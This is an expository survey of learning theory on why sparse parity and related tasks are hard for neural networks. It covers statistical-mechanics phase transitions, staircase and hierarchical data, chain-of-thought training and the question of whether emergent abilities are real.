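SGD with small batches and precise arithmetic can overcome the statistical query limit. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD with one example per step can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. It can therefore learn, from correct labels, the large parities on which noisy gradient descent with full averages fails.

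This requires a specially built network and starting weights. In a similar construction by Abbe and colleagues, the gradients of certain weights contain information about individual examples, and other parts of the network run the algorithm. The designer must choose the algorithm in advance but doesn't need to know which switches are relevant.

Larger batches require only slightly more precise arithmetic, and 23 bits are enough for a batch of a million examples. Rounding errors and batch size therefore can't fully explain why parity is hard for ordinary networks. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights are enough to make both SGD and full gradient descent fail, even with exact gradients, when the target function has almost no correlation with the outputs of random networks.

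More data can also make training slower. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on puzzles with 20 switches, six of them relevant. Training took 1,500 steps with a fixed sample of 16,384 examples. With all 1,048,576 possible settings, it took more than 2,000 steps, and each step took 64 times as much computation. They estimate that using the smaller sample cut total computation by a factor of about 100. Even that sample was far larger than needed to identify the six relevant switches, so the result shows a limit on how much surplus data helps.

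Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in small samples. These make the output weights grow faster, which strengthens the gradients of the hidden units. Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speedup, even though random labels contain no information about the rule. Adjusting the starting weights or step sizes of individual layers removed much of the difference. This suggests training on the larger dataset was slower mainly because the layers were poorly balanced. The product limit sets only a minimum, so the result doesn't contradict it.

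### The price of one more relevant switch

Even where the argument holds, difficulty usually rises much faster than the available resources. With 100 switches, there are 161,700 possible sets of three and 3,921,225 sets of four, so going from three relevant switches to four multiplies the number of candidates by about 24.

Suppose a developer uses ten times as many parameters, steps and examples per step. The product of the three grows a thousandfold. If it was just large enough for three relevant switches, it is now large enough for five but not for six. Another thousandfold increase makes it large enough for seven but not quite for eight.

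Edelman and colleagues describe parity as a maximally hard toy problem, so real tasks may well require fewer resources. A network can need far fewer if it can learn a simple part of the rule first and use it to find the rest, as it can with what theorists call staircase functions.

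## Phase transitions in learning: the statistical-mechanics account

The limits described so far give how fast the number of examples needed grows, but they leave out constant factors. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles, provides these constants for some simple networks. It predicts how many examples per weight a learner needs before an efficient algorithm suddenly succeeds.

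*Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018) explains why statistical mechanics applies to learning. Given some data, a learner can assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights. In many problems, these probabilities follow the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe the states of a magnet. A state's probability falls exponentially as its energy rises, and in learning, settings that fit the data worse have higher energy.

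### The teacher-student model

In the **teacher-student model**, one network with random weights (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) must recover the teacher's weights from the inputs and labels. In the standard version, the student has the same design as the teacher and is given the distribution that produced the teacher's weights. The student can then fail only from too little data or too little computation.

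The simplest teacher is a perceptron, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and the inputs are independent, normally distributed random numbers. The **overlap** *q* between student and teacher is the average product of their corresponding weights. It is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. The student mislabels a fraction arccos(*q*)/π of new inputs, so a student with 80% of the weights right (*q* = 0.6) still gets about 30% of new inputs wrong.

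The other important quantity is α, the ratio of examples to weights. Physicists let the numbers of both grow without limit while keeping α fixed, which makes the thresholds sharp.

### Counting the students that fit

A rough calculation shows where the thresholds come from. The number of students with overlap *q* is about e^(*n*h(*q*)), where

h(q) = −((1+q)/2) ln((1+q)/2) − ((1−q)/2) ln((1−q)/2).

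Each of them labels one example correctly with probability 1 − arccos(*q*)/π. The average number that fit all α*n* examples is therefore about e^(*n*s(*q*)), where

s(q) = h(q) + α ln(1 − arccos(q)/π).

The first term is an entropy, which measures how many students there are, and the second is the penalty for disagreeing with the data. Their sum is a simple version of the **free entropy**, the free energy with its sign reversed.

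With 1.3 examples per weight, s(*q*) starts at −0.21 for an overlap of 0 and rises to a peak of about 0.046 near an overlap of 0.65. It then drops below zero at about 0.9 and returns to exactly zero at 1, where the only student left is a copy of the teacher. For 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, this peak means that an average of about 10²⁰ wrong students fit all the data. With 1,500 examples, the peak is at −0.015, and the average number of wrong students that fit is below one millionth.

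The dip between the hump and the teacher exists because the examples easily rule out students that nearly match the teacher. A student with one wrong weight among 1,000 mislabels 2% of inputs, so 1,300 examples almost certainly include one it gets wrong. A learner therefore can't approach the teacher through students that fit the data better and better.

This calculation gives about 1.45 examples per weight as the point at which only the teacher fits the data. That is too high, because a few unusual datasets that fit an enormous number of students raise the average. Decades ago, physicists used the non-rigorous replica method to estimate the typical number of students that fit, and obtained a threshold of about 1.249. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the formula behind this value in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

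### How a metastable state traps an algorithm

The exact curve for the perceptron also has a hump and a separate peak at the teacher. A learner with unlimited computation can find the highest point on the curve. The best known efficient method for this problem, **approximate message passing (AMP)**, repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight and its uncertainty. In a large network, AMP's next overlap with the teacher depends only on its current overlap. It starts with no information, at the low end of the curve, and stops at the first peak it reaches, even if a later peak is higher.

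As α grows, the perceptron passes through three stages:

- Below 1.249 examples per weight, the hump is the highest point. A student can learn something about the teacher, but no method can recover it exactly.
- Between 1.249 and about 1.493, the teacher is the highest point but the hump is still there. The data determine the answer, and AMP stops short of it.
- Above 1.493, the hump has flattened into a slope that leads to the teacher, and AMP recovers it.

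The middle range is the **hard phase**. Physicists call a jump between two separate peaks a first-order phase transition, and freezing is a familiar example. Very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C, even though ice is more stable, because the water must pass through less stable arrangements to freeze. The supercooled liquid is in a **metastable state**, and so is AMP when it stops at the hump.

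With 1,000 weights, about 1,250 examples determine the teacher and about 1,490 let AMP find it. The additional 240 or so examples add no new information about the weights, but they keep AMP from getting stuck. This is another way surplus data can save computation, and the improvement is abrupt even if the data grow gradually. The ratio of 1.493 examples per weight already appeared in early work on the perceptron, but Barbier and colleagues note that it had no algorithmic meaning there.

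Whether there is a hard phase depends on the problem. If the teacher's weights are normally distributed, with some set to zero, the error falls smoothly as α grows and AMP is optimal throughout. Barbier and colleagues also studied a "symmetric door" teacher, which does have a hard phase. Its weights are +1 or −1, and its label depends only on whether the size of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. With the cutoff at about 0.67, which makes both labels equally common, the teacher can be determined from one example per weight, the minimum possible. AMP, however, is no better than guessing below 1.36 examples per weight and succeeds only above 1.566. A standard network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more data.

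In other cases, extra information helps only an efficient algorithm. In another example, the output is the weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so about half of the outputs are zero and reveal only that the sum wasn't positive. These zeros reduce the number of examples that AMP needs, but not the number needed to determine the weights.

### When hidden units have to specialize

A perceptron has no hidden units, so it has no internal features to learn. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a teacher network with a hidden layer. Each of the *K* hidden units computes the sign of its own weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is their majority vote.

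With few examples, the best student gives all its hidden units the same weights, as if the teacher were a single perceptron. With more data, each unit comes to match a different unit of the teacher. This specialization is a form of feature learning. For two hidden units with normally distributed weights, it begins at about 2.04 examples per input, and the error then falls quickly. If the weights are +1 or −1, there is a hard phase between about 1.54 examples per input, where the data first determine the teacher, and about 1.99, where AMP can first recover it.

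The gap is much larger when the teacher has many hidden units. A specialized solution first appears as a lower peak at about 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the highest peak at about 7.65. Until then, even the best possible student has an error rate of about 28%. The optimal error then drops sharply, but AMP stays at 28% until the number of examples per input reaches at least the order of *K*², where *K* is the number of hidden units. If the teacher has 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, about 765,000 examples are enough in principle for a specialized student, but AMP needs on the order of 10 million, ignoring constant factors.

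These figures come from a limit in which the number of inputs grows first and then the number of hidden units, and the proof relies on one unproven technical assumption. The idea that the range is hard for every efficient method is a conjecture based on AMP's record in similar problems.

### What a larger student can change

The ratio α depends on the number of weights in the teacher, so making the student larger does not change it. If width helps in this setting, it must do so without changing α. Aubin and colleagues report that in previously studied models, no known efficient method generalizes better than AMP, even when the student has more parameters than the teacher.

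Gradient descent, however, often does worse than AMP. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022) explain in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* that the metastable state is glassy, or made up of a great many separate valleys. Gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to the next and can get stuck in a valley. AMP avoids the valleys because it updates probabilities for all the weights instead. As a result, gradient methods can need more data than AMP when there is a hard phase.

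A wider network might narrow this gap. Gamarnik and colleagues suggest that extra parameters and the randomness in SGD may be useful partly because they help training get past these obstacles. They cite early support from phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements whose signs are unknown. On this account, width would bring gradient descent closer to the best efficient algorithm, but only more data could get that algorithm out of the hard phase.

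### Single-index models and the information exponent

In the perceptron and in small committee machines, the number of examples needed to determine the teacher is proportional to the number of inputs, and so is the number an efficient algorithm needs. For other teachers, the number an efficient algorithm needs grows faster. The standard examples are **single-index models**, in which the label depends on *d* normally distributed inputs only through one weighted sum, *z*. A link function turns *z* into the label, perhaps with added noise. The learner usually knows the link function and has to find the weights in the sum, called the direction. With unlimited computation, a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough.

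How hard the direction is to find with SGD depends on how the label correlates with the Hermite polynomials in *z*. The first three are *z*, *z*² − 1 and *z*³ − 3*z*, up to constant factors, and any two of them are uncorrelated. The **information exponent** is the degree of the lowest-degree one that correlates with the label. It is 1 if the label tends to rise or fall with *z*, 2 if the label is *z*², and 3 if it is *z*³ − 3*z*.

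*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a high exponent weakens the gradient. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√*d* with the true one. With exponent ℓ, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to that overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1, while the noise from a single example is about √*d*. Averaging over *d*^(ℓ−1) examples is just enough to make the gradient point closer to the true direction than a random guess would. For 1,000 inputs and the label *z*³ − 3*z*, that is about a million examples, although on the order of 1,000 are enough to determine the direction.

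### How reusing data lowers the requirement

This estimate assumes that SGD uses each example once and minimizes squared error. The label then enters the gradient only as a multiplying factor, so SGD can use only direct correlations with the label. A function of the label can be much more informative. For example, the label *z*³ − 3*z* has no correlation with *z*, since the average of *z*⁴ − 3*z*² is 3 − 3 = 0. But the cube of the label does correlate with *z*, since their product averages 324. Cubing the labels therefore lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.

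SGD can produce a similar effect by using an example twice, so repeated passes over the data can extract information that a single pass misses. The first step changes the weights by an amount proportional to the label. When the same example returns, the network's response to it already depends on the label, and the new gradient multiplies that response by the label again, which produces higher powers of the label. Chen and colleagues report that earlier work used this to learn any polynomial link function with about *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors.

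*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the **generative exponent** *s* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. If the label is *z* times independent noise with an average of zero, the label's average is zero for every *z*, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the label gives an average proportional to *z*², so the generative exponent is 2.

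They prove that efficient statistical query algorithms need at least on the order of *d*^(*s*/2) examples, and they give an algorithm that succeeds with about that many, or with about *d* if *s* is 1. The gap between the number of examples needed to determine the direction and the number needed to find it efficiently grows with *d* only when *s* is above 2. For example, the link function *z*² exp(−*z*²) has *s* = 4. With 1,000 inputs, determining the direction takes about 1,000 examples and finding it efficiently takes about a million, again ignoring constants.

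Single-pass SGD would need about *d*³ examples, or a billion. Chen and colleagues closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer by combining transformations of the label with small, carefully designed perturbations of the weights. Their gradient method matches the statistical query bound up to logarithmic factors for every generative exponent, and in their experiments with *s* = 4 the number of examples grew roughly as *d*². So networks can reach the best known trade-off with a method designed for this problem, but the result doesn't show that ordinary training does.

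Transforming the labels doesn't help with sparse parity, because its label has only two values and any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

### Noise and symmetry

Large generative exponents may be rare outside parity. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that most other functions with large exponents require precise cancellations, which a small change to the function often destroys. They consider symmetry a more natural source of difficulty. If a link function gives the same label for *z* and −*z*, the generative exponent is typically 2. Efficient learning then needs only a number of examples proportional to *d*, but it starts abruptly when that number reaches a threshold.

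Noise can open a large gap even in this apparently easy class. The **noise sensitivity exponent** β is the lowest power of the link function that correlates with *z*² − 1. It is 1 for *z*² − 1 itself and 2 for the fourth Hermite polynomial, *z*⁴ − 6*z*² + 3, because that polynomial is uncorrelated with *z*² − 1 but its square is not.

Let λ be the ratio of signal to noise. When λ is small, an algorithm with unlimited computation can learn something about the direction from about 1/λ examples per input, while AMP needs about 1/λ^β. With λ = 0.01 and β = 2, that is roughly 100 and 10,000 examples per input. At β = 1, the two requirements grow at the same rate as λ shrinks.

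The same exponent applies to wide committee machines whose hidden units have a symmetric response. For a student learning one hidden unit, the others' contributions act as noise. With *p* hidden units, specialization is possible in principle with about *p* examples per input, but AMP needs about *p*^β. This may explain why networks with many features can be hard to learn even when each feature would be easy to learn alone.

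### Low-degree polynomials and the Franz-Parisi criterion

AMP is a poor guide to hardness when the number of examples an efficient algorithm needs grows faster than the number of weights. Gamarnik and colleagues limit their conjecture that AMP is optimal to problems in which the two grow at the same rate. For other problems, theorists use different criteria, which are closely related to the free-entropy curve.

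One of them, the **low-degree** method, starts with the easier task of distinguishing a teacher's data from data whose labels are unrelated to the inputs. It considers only algorithms that compute a polynomial of limited degree from the data. According to the low-degree conjecture, if no such polynomial can distinguish the two kinds of data, no efficient algorithm can. Damian and colleagues show that for single-index models this method gives the same threshold as statistical queries, *d*^(*s*/2).

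A short calculation shows why. For any teacher, we can compute how much more likely it makes a dataset than unconnected labels would. Take two random teachers whose directions have overlap *m*, multiply their two likelihood ratios, and average the product over datasets with unconnected labels. For *N* examples the result is

(1 + c mˢ + …)ᴺ,

where *c* is a positive constant and the remaining terms contain higher powers of *m*. Two random directions typically have an overlap of about 1/√*d*. The result therefore stays close to 1 as long as *N* is well below *d*^(*s*/2), and then the data contain no signal that an average over typical teachers could reveal.

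Pairs of random teachers that are almost identical are exponentially rare, but they contribute so much that the average over all pairs can become enormous once *N* is of the order of *d*. This is also the scale at which the data start to determine the direction. The **Franz-Parisi criterion** leaves out these rare pairs and predicts that a problem is hard if the average over the remaining pairs stays bounded.

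On the free-entropy curve, the criterion concerns only the region near zero overlap, where an algorithm without prior information has to start. A high peak at the teacher doesn't help such an algorithm if nothing near the start leads towards it. The low-degree method instead keeps all pairs of teachers and drops the terms that only high-degree polynomials can detect. Both methods give the same exponent here. For signals hidden in additive Gaussian noise, mathematicians have proved that the two criteria largely agree.

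### Algorithms that beat the predictions

None of these criteria proves that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, which solves noiseless parity, also solves a related problem for which the physics predicts a hard phase. Gamarnik and colleagues describe a more surprising exception, noiseless phase retrieval. This problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but the LLL algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a grid of points, solves it efficiently from the fewest examples that determine the signal.

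Like Gaussian elimination, LLL fails if there is noise, and both algorithms' running times grow faster than the size of the data. Gamarnik and colleagues therefore ask whether AMP might be optimal only among efficient algorithms that tolerate noise, or among those whose running time is proportional to the size of the data. Optimality among noise-tolerant algorithms would still matter for neural networks, because ordinary gradient training tolerates noisy labels.

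### From ideal teachers to real networks

A more serious objection is that real learning problems differ from these models. The theorems assume that the components of each input are independent random numbers, but neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly related. They also assume that the learner knows what kind of network produced the labels. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it doesn't, and they expect their algorithm to have trouble converging on inputs that aren't random. Nobody knows how many weights the "teacher" behind human language has, so α can't be calculated for a language model. Claims that language models go through phase transitions therefore need separate evidence.

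Simon and colleagues defend solvable models as a step towards a theory of real networks. Physicists learned from the hydrogen atom before they could treat more complicated atoms, and any complete theory of deep learning will have to cover the simple cases too. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. Their best example is a theory of very wide networks that shows how to scale the step size with width, so that developers can tune it on a small model and use nearly the same setting on a large one.

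That success supports the general approach but is little evidence about hard phases, because it concerns keeping training stable as networks grow. Simon and colleagues concede that each nonlinear model captures only part of the learning process and that "no unified framework has emerged". They expect a theory of realistic deep learning to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and sparse parity could well be one of them.

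They list a theory of natural data among the main open problems. In the models above, the inputs are pure noise and only the labels have structure, so an algorithm at zero overlap often has no signal to follow. Real data may contain simpler patterns that training can learn first, which would keep it from getting stuck at zero overlap.

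## Data that break a hard function into easier steps

In parity, a learner that knows only some of the relevant switches predicts no better than one that knows none. Replacing the light bulb with a dial that shows x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each switch counts as +1 or −1, removes this difficulty. The reading still depends on only three of the *n* switches, and the last term is the parity of all three, but training can now find the switches one at a time.

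Switch 1 is easy to find because the dial averages 1 when the switch is on and −1 when it is off. Switches 2 and 3 can't be found this way at first, because the average reading is zero whether each is on or off. But among examples with switch 1 on, the dial shows 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 2 when switch 2 is on and 0 when it is off. When switches 1 and 2 are both on, the dial shows 2 + x₃, so switch 3 can be found too.

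A hidden unit can pick out these examples without help. Suppose a unit replaces negative totals with zero, and its only nonzero weight so far is a weight of 1 on switch 1. It responds only when switch 1 is on, so only those examples contribute to its gradient. If the loss is again minus the target times the output, the gradient has size 1/2 for weight 2 and is zero for weight 3 and all the irrelevant weights. A unit with equal weights on switches 1 and 2 responds only when both are on, and its gradient for weight 3 has size 1/4. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first unit's gradients for weights 2 and 3 are both zero, so its weight on switch 1 doesn't help it learn the other two.

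Functions like the dial's are called **staircase functions**. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares a staircase of four switches with the product of the same four. If there are *n* switches in total, SGD with one fresh example per step needs on the order of *n* steps to learn the staircase and *n*³ to learn the product. With 100 switches, that is about a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the product, ignoring constant factors.

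### Leap complexity

Any function of the switches is a weighted sum of products such as x₁ or x₁x₂x₃. Each ordering of these products has a largest number of new switches that any product adds to the ones before it. The **leap** of the function is the smallest such number across all orderings. The staircase has a leap of 1, and the product of four switches has a leap of 4. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last product adds four new switches.

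Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows as *n*^(leap − 1), or as *n* if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The largest leap therefore accounts for most of the training time. For a product of six switches out of 100, the formula gives about 10 billion steps. Adding the product of the first three switches to the target lowers the leap from 6 to 3 and the number of steps to about 10,000. A learner with fixed features needs on the order of *n*⁶ examples with or without the addition.

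In one experiment, the target was the sum of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 switches out of 100. A network with 300 hidden units learned the products from shortest to longest. At each stage, its error stayed flat while it searched for the next group of switches, then fell quickly. The products add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new switches in turn. These are the leaps, and the stages took roughly *n*, *n*³, *n*³ and *n*⁴ steps, where *n* is 100. By the same formula, learning the product of 14 switches without the shorter products would take about 10²⁶ steps.

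The proof covers a narrower case, in which the inputs are normally distributed, the network has one hidden layer, its two layers are trained separately and the size of the weights is limited. The conjecture applies only if the number of relevant switches stays fixed as *n* grows, and it allows for exceptional combinations of coefficients that take longer.

### The random hierarchy model

Hints can come from the target itself, as in a staircase function, or from the way the inputs are built up. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies the second case with artificial data that imitate the layered structure of images and language. For example, a picture contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes contain edges.

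The **random hierarchy model** starts from a class label and replaces it with one of *m* allowed pairs of symbols. It then replaces each symbol with one of *m* allowed pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels. The allowed pairs are random but fixed for the whole dataset, and no pair can replace more than one symbol. With three levels, the result is a string of eight symbols. The learner receives the string and the label but none of the symbols in between. Pairs that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the label.

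If a task has three levels, eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight synonyms per symbol, the model can produce all 16.8 million strings of eight symbols. In tests with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings to learn the task. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy needed about *c* × *m*^*L* examples, where *c* is the number of classes. For the three-level task, that is 4,096 examples. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes both growth rates as conjectures based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

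The figure of 4,096 can be explained by counting. There are 64 possible pairs at the start of a string and eight classes, so each combination of pair and class occurs about eight times in 4,096 examples. Chance makes these counts vary by about 1/√8, or 35%. Because the rules are random, some pairs really are more common in some classes than in others, and these differences are also about 35%. They exceed the chance variation only when there are more than about 4,096 examples. A learner can then recognize synonyms, because two synonyms are equally common within any given class. It can replace each pair with one symbol, which shortens the string from eight symbols to four, and repeat the procedure.

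Cagnetta and colleagues found signs of this in trained networks. At about the predicted number of training examples, exchanging synonyms in the input no longer changed the networks' internal representations. The researchers then chose rules that made each pair as common in one class as in any other, which removes the correlation between pairs and labels and turns the smallest version of the task into parity. Deep networks did little better than guessing on this task, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Depth therefore helped only when parts of the input were correlated with the label.

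### Hierarchies that resemble language

A language model doesn't receive class labels, but it can use correlations between tokens. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string. Symbols further apart in the hierarchy are more weakly correlated, so a network needs more data to use those correlations. With 24 symbols, six synonyms and strings of length 16, their formula predicts that a transformer needs about 7,000 examples to use the last 4 positions, 250,000 to use the last 8 and 9 million to use all 16. The transformer's loss fell in corresponding steps.

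Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, need only about 40,000 and 250,000 examples for the second and third stages. They can reuse a rule learned at one position at all the others, so each further level multiplies the data needed by 6 instead of 36. Both kinds of network go through the stages in the same order and differ only in how much data they need.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also extends the model, making some rules far more common than others, as phrasings are in real text. In classification, the rules' frequencies then determine how fast the error falls with more data, but in next-token prediction the hierarchy still determines this.

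*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol expands into either two or three others. The learner must work out where each phrase begins and ends, and some strings have more than one possible structure, as in a sentence that begins "the complex houses". The paper's theory predicts that the amount of data needed grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers matched this prediction. Fitting such a grammar to sentences is NP-hard in general, so these results depend on the rules being random.

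### Intermediate steps as training data

Training data can also include the intermediate steps. For parity, each example could list the switch settings, then x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the answer, and the network learns to predict every entry in this list. This turns a parity of *k* switches into a series of easy problems, because each entry depends on only two earlier ones, the previous product and one more switch. The network still has to discover which switches matter.

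*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to learn parity from the final answers alone, if the gradients' size is bounded by a power of *n*. When the training data also include the intermediate products, a recurrent network learns parity efficiently. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the negative result to training on a finite dataset. Its proof relies on small errors in the gradient, as the statistical query limits do, so specially built networks are exceptions to both.

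A network can learn from intermediate steps without writing them out when it answers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes training in stages, with intermediate results as targets at each stage. If 64 of 128 switches are relevant, a transformer with six layers needs six stages and batches of slightly more than 128² (about 16,000) examples, ignoring constants, even though there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible sets of 64 switches. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns parity by gradually shortening the written steps during training. The steps thus help the network find the right weights, in addition to providing extra computation when the network writes them out at answer time.

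Different people will rarely write the steps in the same order. In experiments for *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers still learned parity when the order varied between training examples, and the number of examples and the training time grew only about linearly with *k*. Even an incomplete hint can help. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a task in which revealing one of three relevant bits reduces the number of examples needed from the order of *n*² to about *n*.

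### The globality barrier

Parity is an artificial task, but other problems also lack partial clues. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define the **globality degree** of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give usable information about the answer. The parity of *k* switches has degree *k* if those *k* are at most half of all the switches. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

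Their main example is a network of roads in which 2*n* towns lie either on a single ring road or on two separate rings of *n* towns each. The input lists the roads between neighbouring towns in no useful order, and the task is to decide whether two given towns are connected. Any *n* − 1 roads look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, using 512 fresh examples per step. The number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. The smallest model failed to learn rings of seven or more towns within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples. When the training data included the route from one town to the next, each entry in the route depended on only about three earlier tokens, and transformers learned the task easily. Giving a model space for intermediate tokens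 is not enough if the data don't specify what to write there. For a variant with three rings, they prove that gradient descent on the average loss fails with or without this space.

The barrier disappears if the data contain shortcuts. On random road maps with 24 towns and 24 roads, a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. It seems to have relied on clues such as how many roads leave each town. A network can therefore do well on a natural task without learning the long chain of reasoning the task appears to require.

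### Training on several tasks at once

Hints for one task might also come from another. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) tests this for in-context learning, in which a model predicts an unknown function's next value from examples in its input, without changing its weights. When a transformer trains on one family of functions, its loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops. Training on several families together shortened this plateau, even when some families were much more common than others.

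The one exception was Regbench, a task of learning artificial languages from examples, which shortened the other tasks' plateaus but not its own. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces the main effect with linear regression and two other kinds of regression, and notes that no clear theory explains when diversity helps. One hypothesis is that all the tasks require a common skill, such as comparing the new input with the earlier examples, and that a mixture makes this skill easier to learn. If so, the tasks help each other without forming a staircase.

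### Whether real text contains the steps

These results suggest another reason why scale makes hard tasks learnable. A large collection of text contains worked solutions, simpler versions of hard problems and explanations of single steps. A small collection may contain too few of these for a network to learn from. With more data, the network could learn a hard skill in several easy stages. The extra data would then reduce the computation needed by making the search itself easier, as well as by providing more examples.

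A simple calculation shows roughly how common the easier examples have to be. Suppose the answer is the product of six switches out of 100, but 1% of the examples give the product of the first three of those six instead. Without these easier examples, the leap formula gives about 10 billion training steps. Learning the product of three would take about 10,000 steps if every example gave it. At 1%, the signal is 100 times weaker, so learning it takes 100² times as many steps, or about 100 million in total. The other three switches are then easy to find. The easier examples therefore still reduce training about a hundredfold, but if they make up only one in a thousand, training takes about as long as it would without them.

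Rarer hints can help if the network can recognize the examples that contain them, for instance by a phrase that introduces a worked solution. If hints make up 1% of the data, the number of examples needed then increases by a factor of 100 rather than 10,000. A larger sample of the same kind of text contains more hints, though in the same proportion. Adding textbooks or computer code may also raise the proportion.

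*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for part of this argument from Wikipedia articles and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. The correlation between two tokens fell with their distance *t* roughly as 1/*t*^β, where β was 0.94 for the articles and 0.88 for the stories. Sampling noise falls as one over the square root of the amount of text, so detecting correlations at twice the distance takes about 3.7 times as much text for the articles and 3.4 times for the stories.

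They also estimated how the uncertainty about the next token falls as the number of preceding tokens grows. This gave a second exponent, γ, of 0.265 for the articles and 0.325 for the stories. If a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within the distance it can detect, its avoidable loss should fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of γ/(2β), or about 0.14 for the articles and 0.185 for the stories. The losses of transformers trained on each collection agreed with these predictions over most of the range tested.

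This is good evidence that more text lets networks use clues from further away. However, the estimate of γ came from the losses of trained networks, and the tests reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. The theory also concerns the average loss, and correlations between distant tokens don't show that a series of clues leads to any particular hard skill.

Evidence that real text resembles a hierarchy is more limited. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a language model that combines neighbouring tokens into longer and longer spans. On TinyStories, its next-token predictions were close to the best possible for contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens they tested, deep transformers did better, although this may be because the tree model was harder to train. For images, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning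 to classify a standard ten-class dataset requires about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed that the hierarchy has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and did not measure either number.

The results on leaps, explicit steps and task mixtures come from synthetic tasks, and none of these studies measures how often a real corpus contains the steps towards a specific hard skill. A direct test would be to remove those steps from the training text, replace them with the same amount of other material, and check whether a model of the same size still learns the skill.

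## Sudden abilities and smooth loss curves

As a language model grows, its average loss falls smoothly, but its score on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise sharply. Wei and colleagues include arithmetic among their examples of such emergent abilities. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of LaMDA, a family of language models from Google, jumped at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation.

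People draw three conclusions from curves like this: that the score jumps, that nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models, and, most boldly, that something inside the model changes abruptly at that size. The plot shows the first directly. A score can jump predictably, and it can jump while the model changes only gradually, so each conclusion needs its own evidence.

The task alone doesn't determine the model size at which a score jumps either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do substantially better than guessing, while Chinchilla needed only a quarter as many.

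### How the choice of metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. If an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. If four models of increasing size have *p* values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero and appear unable to do the task at all.

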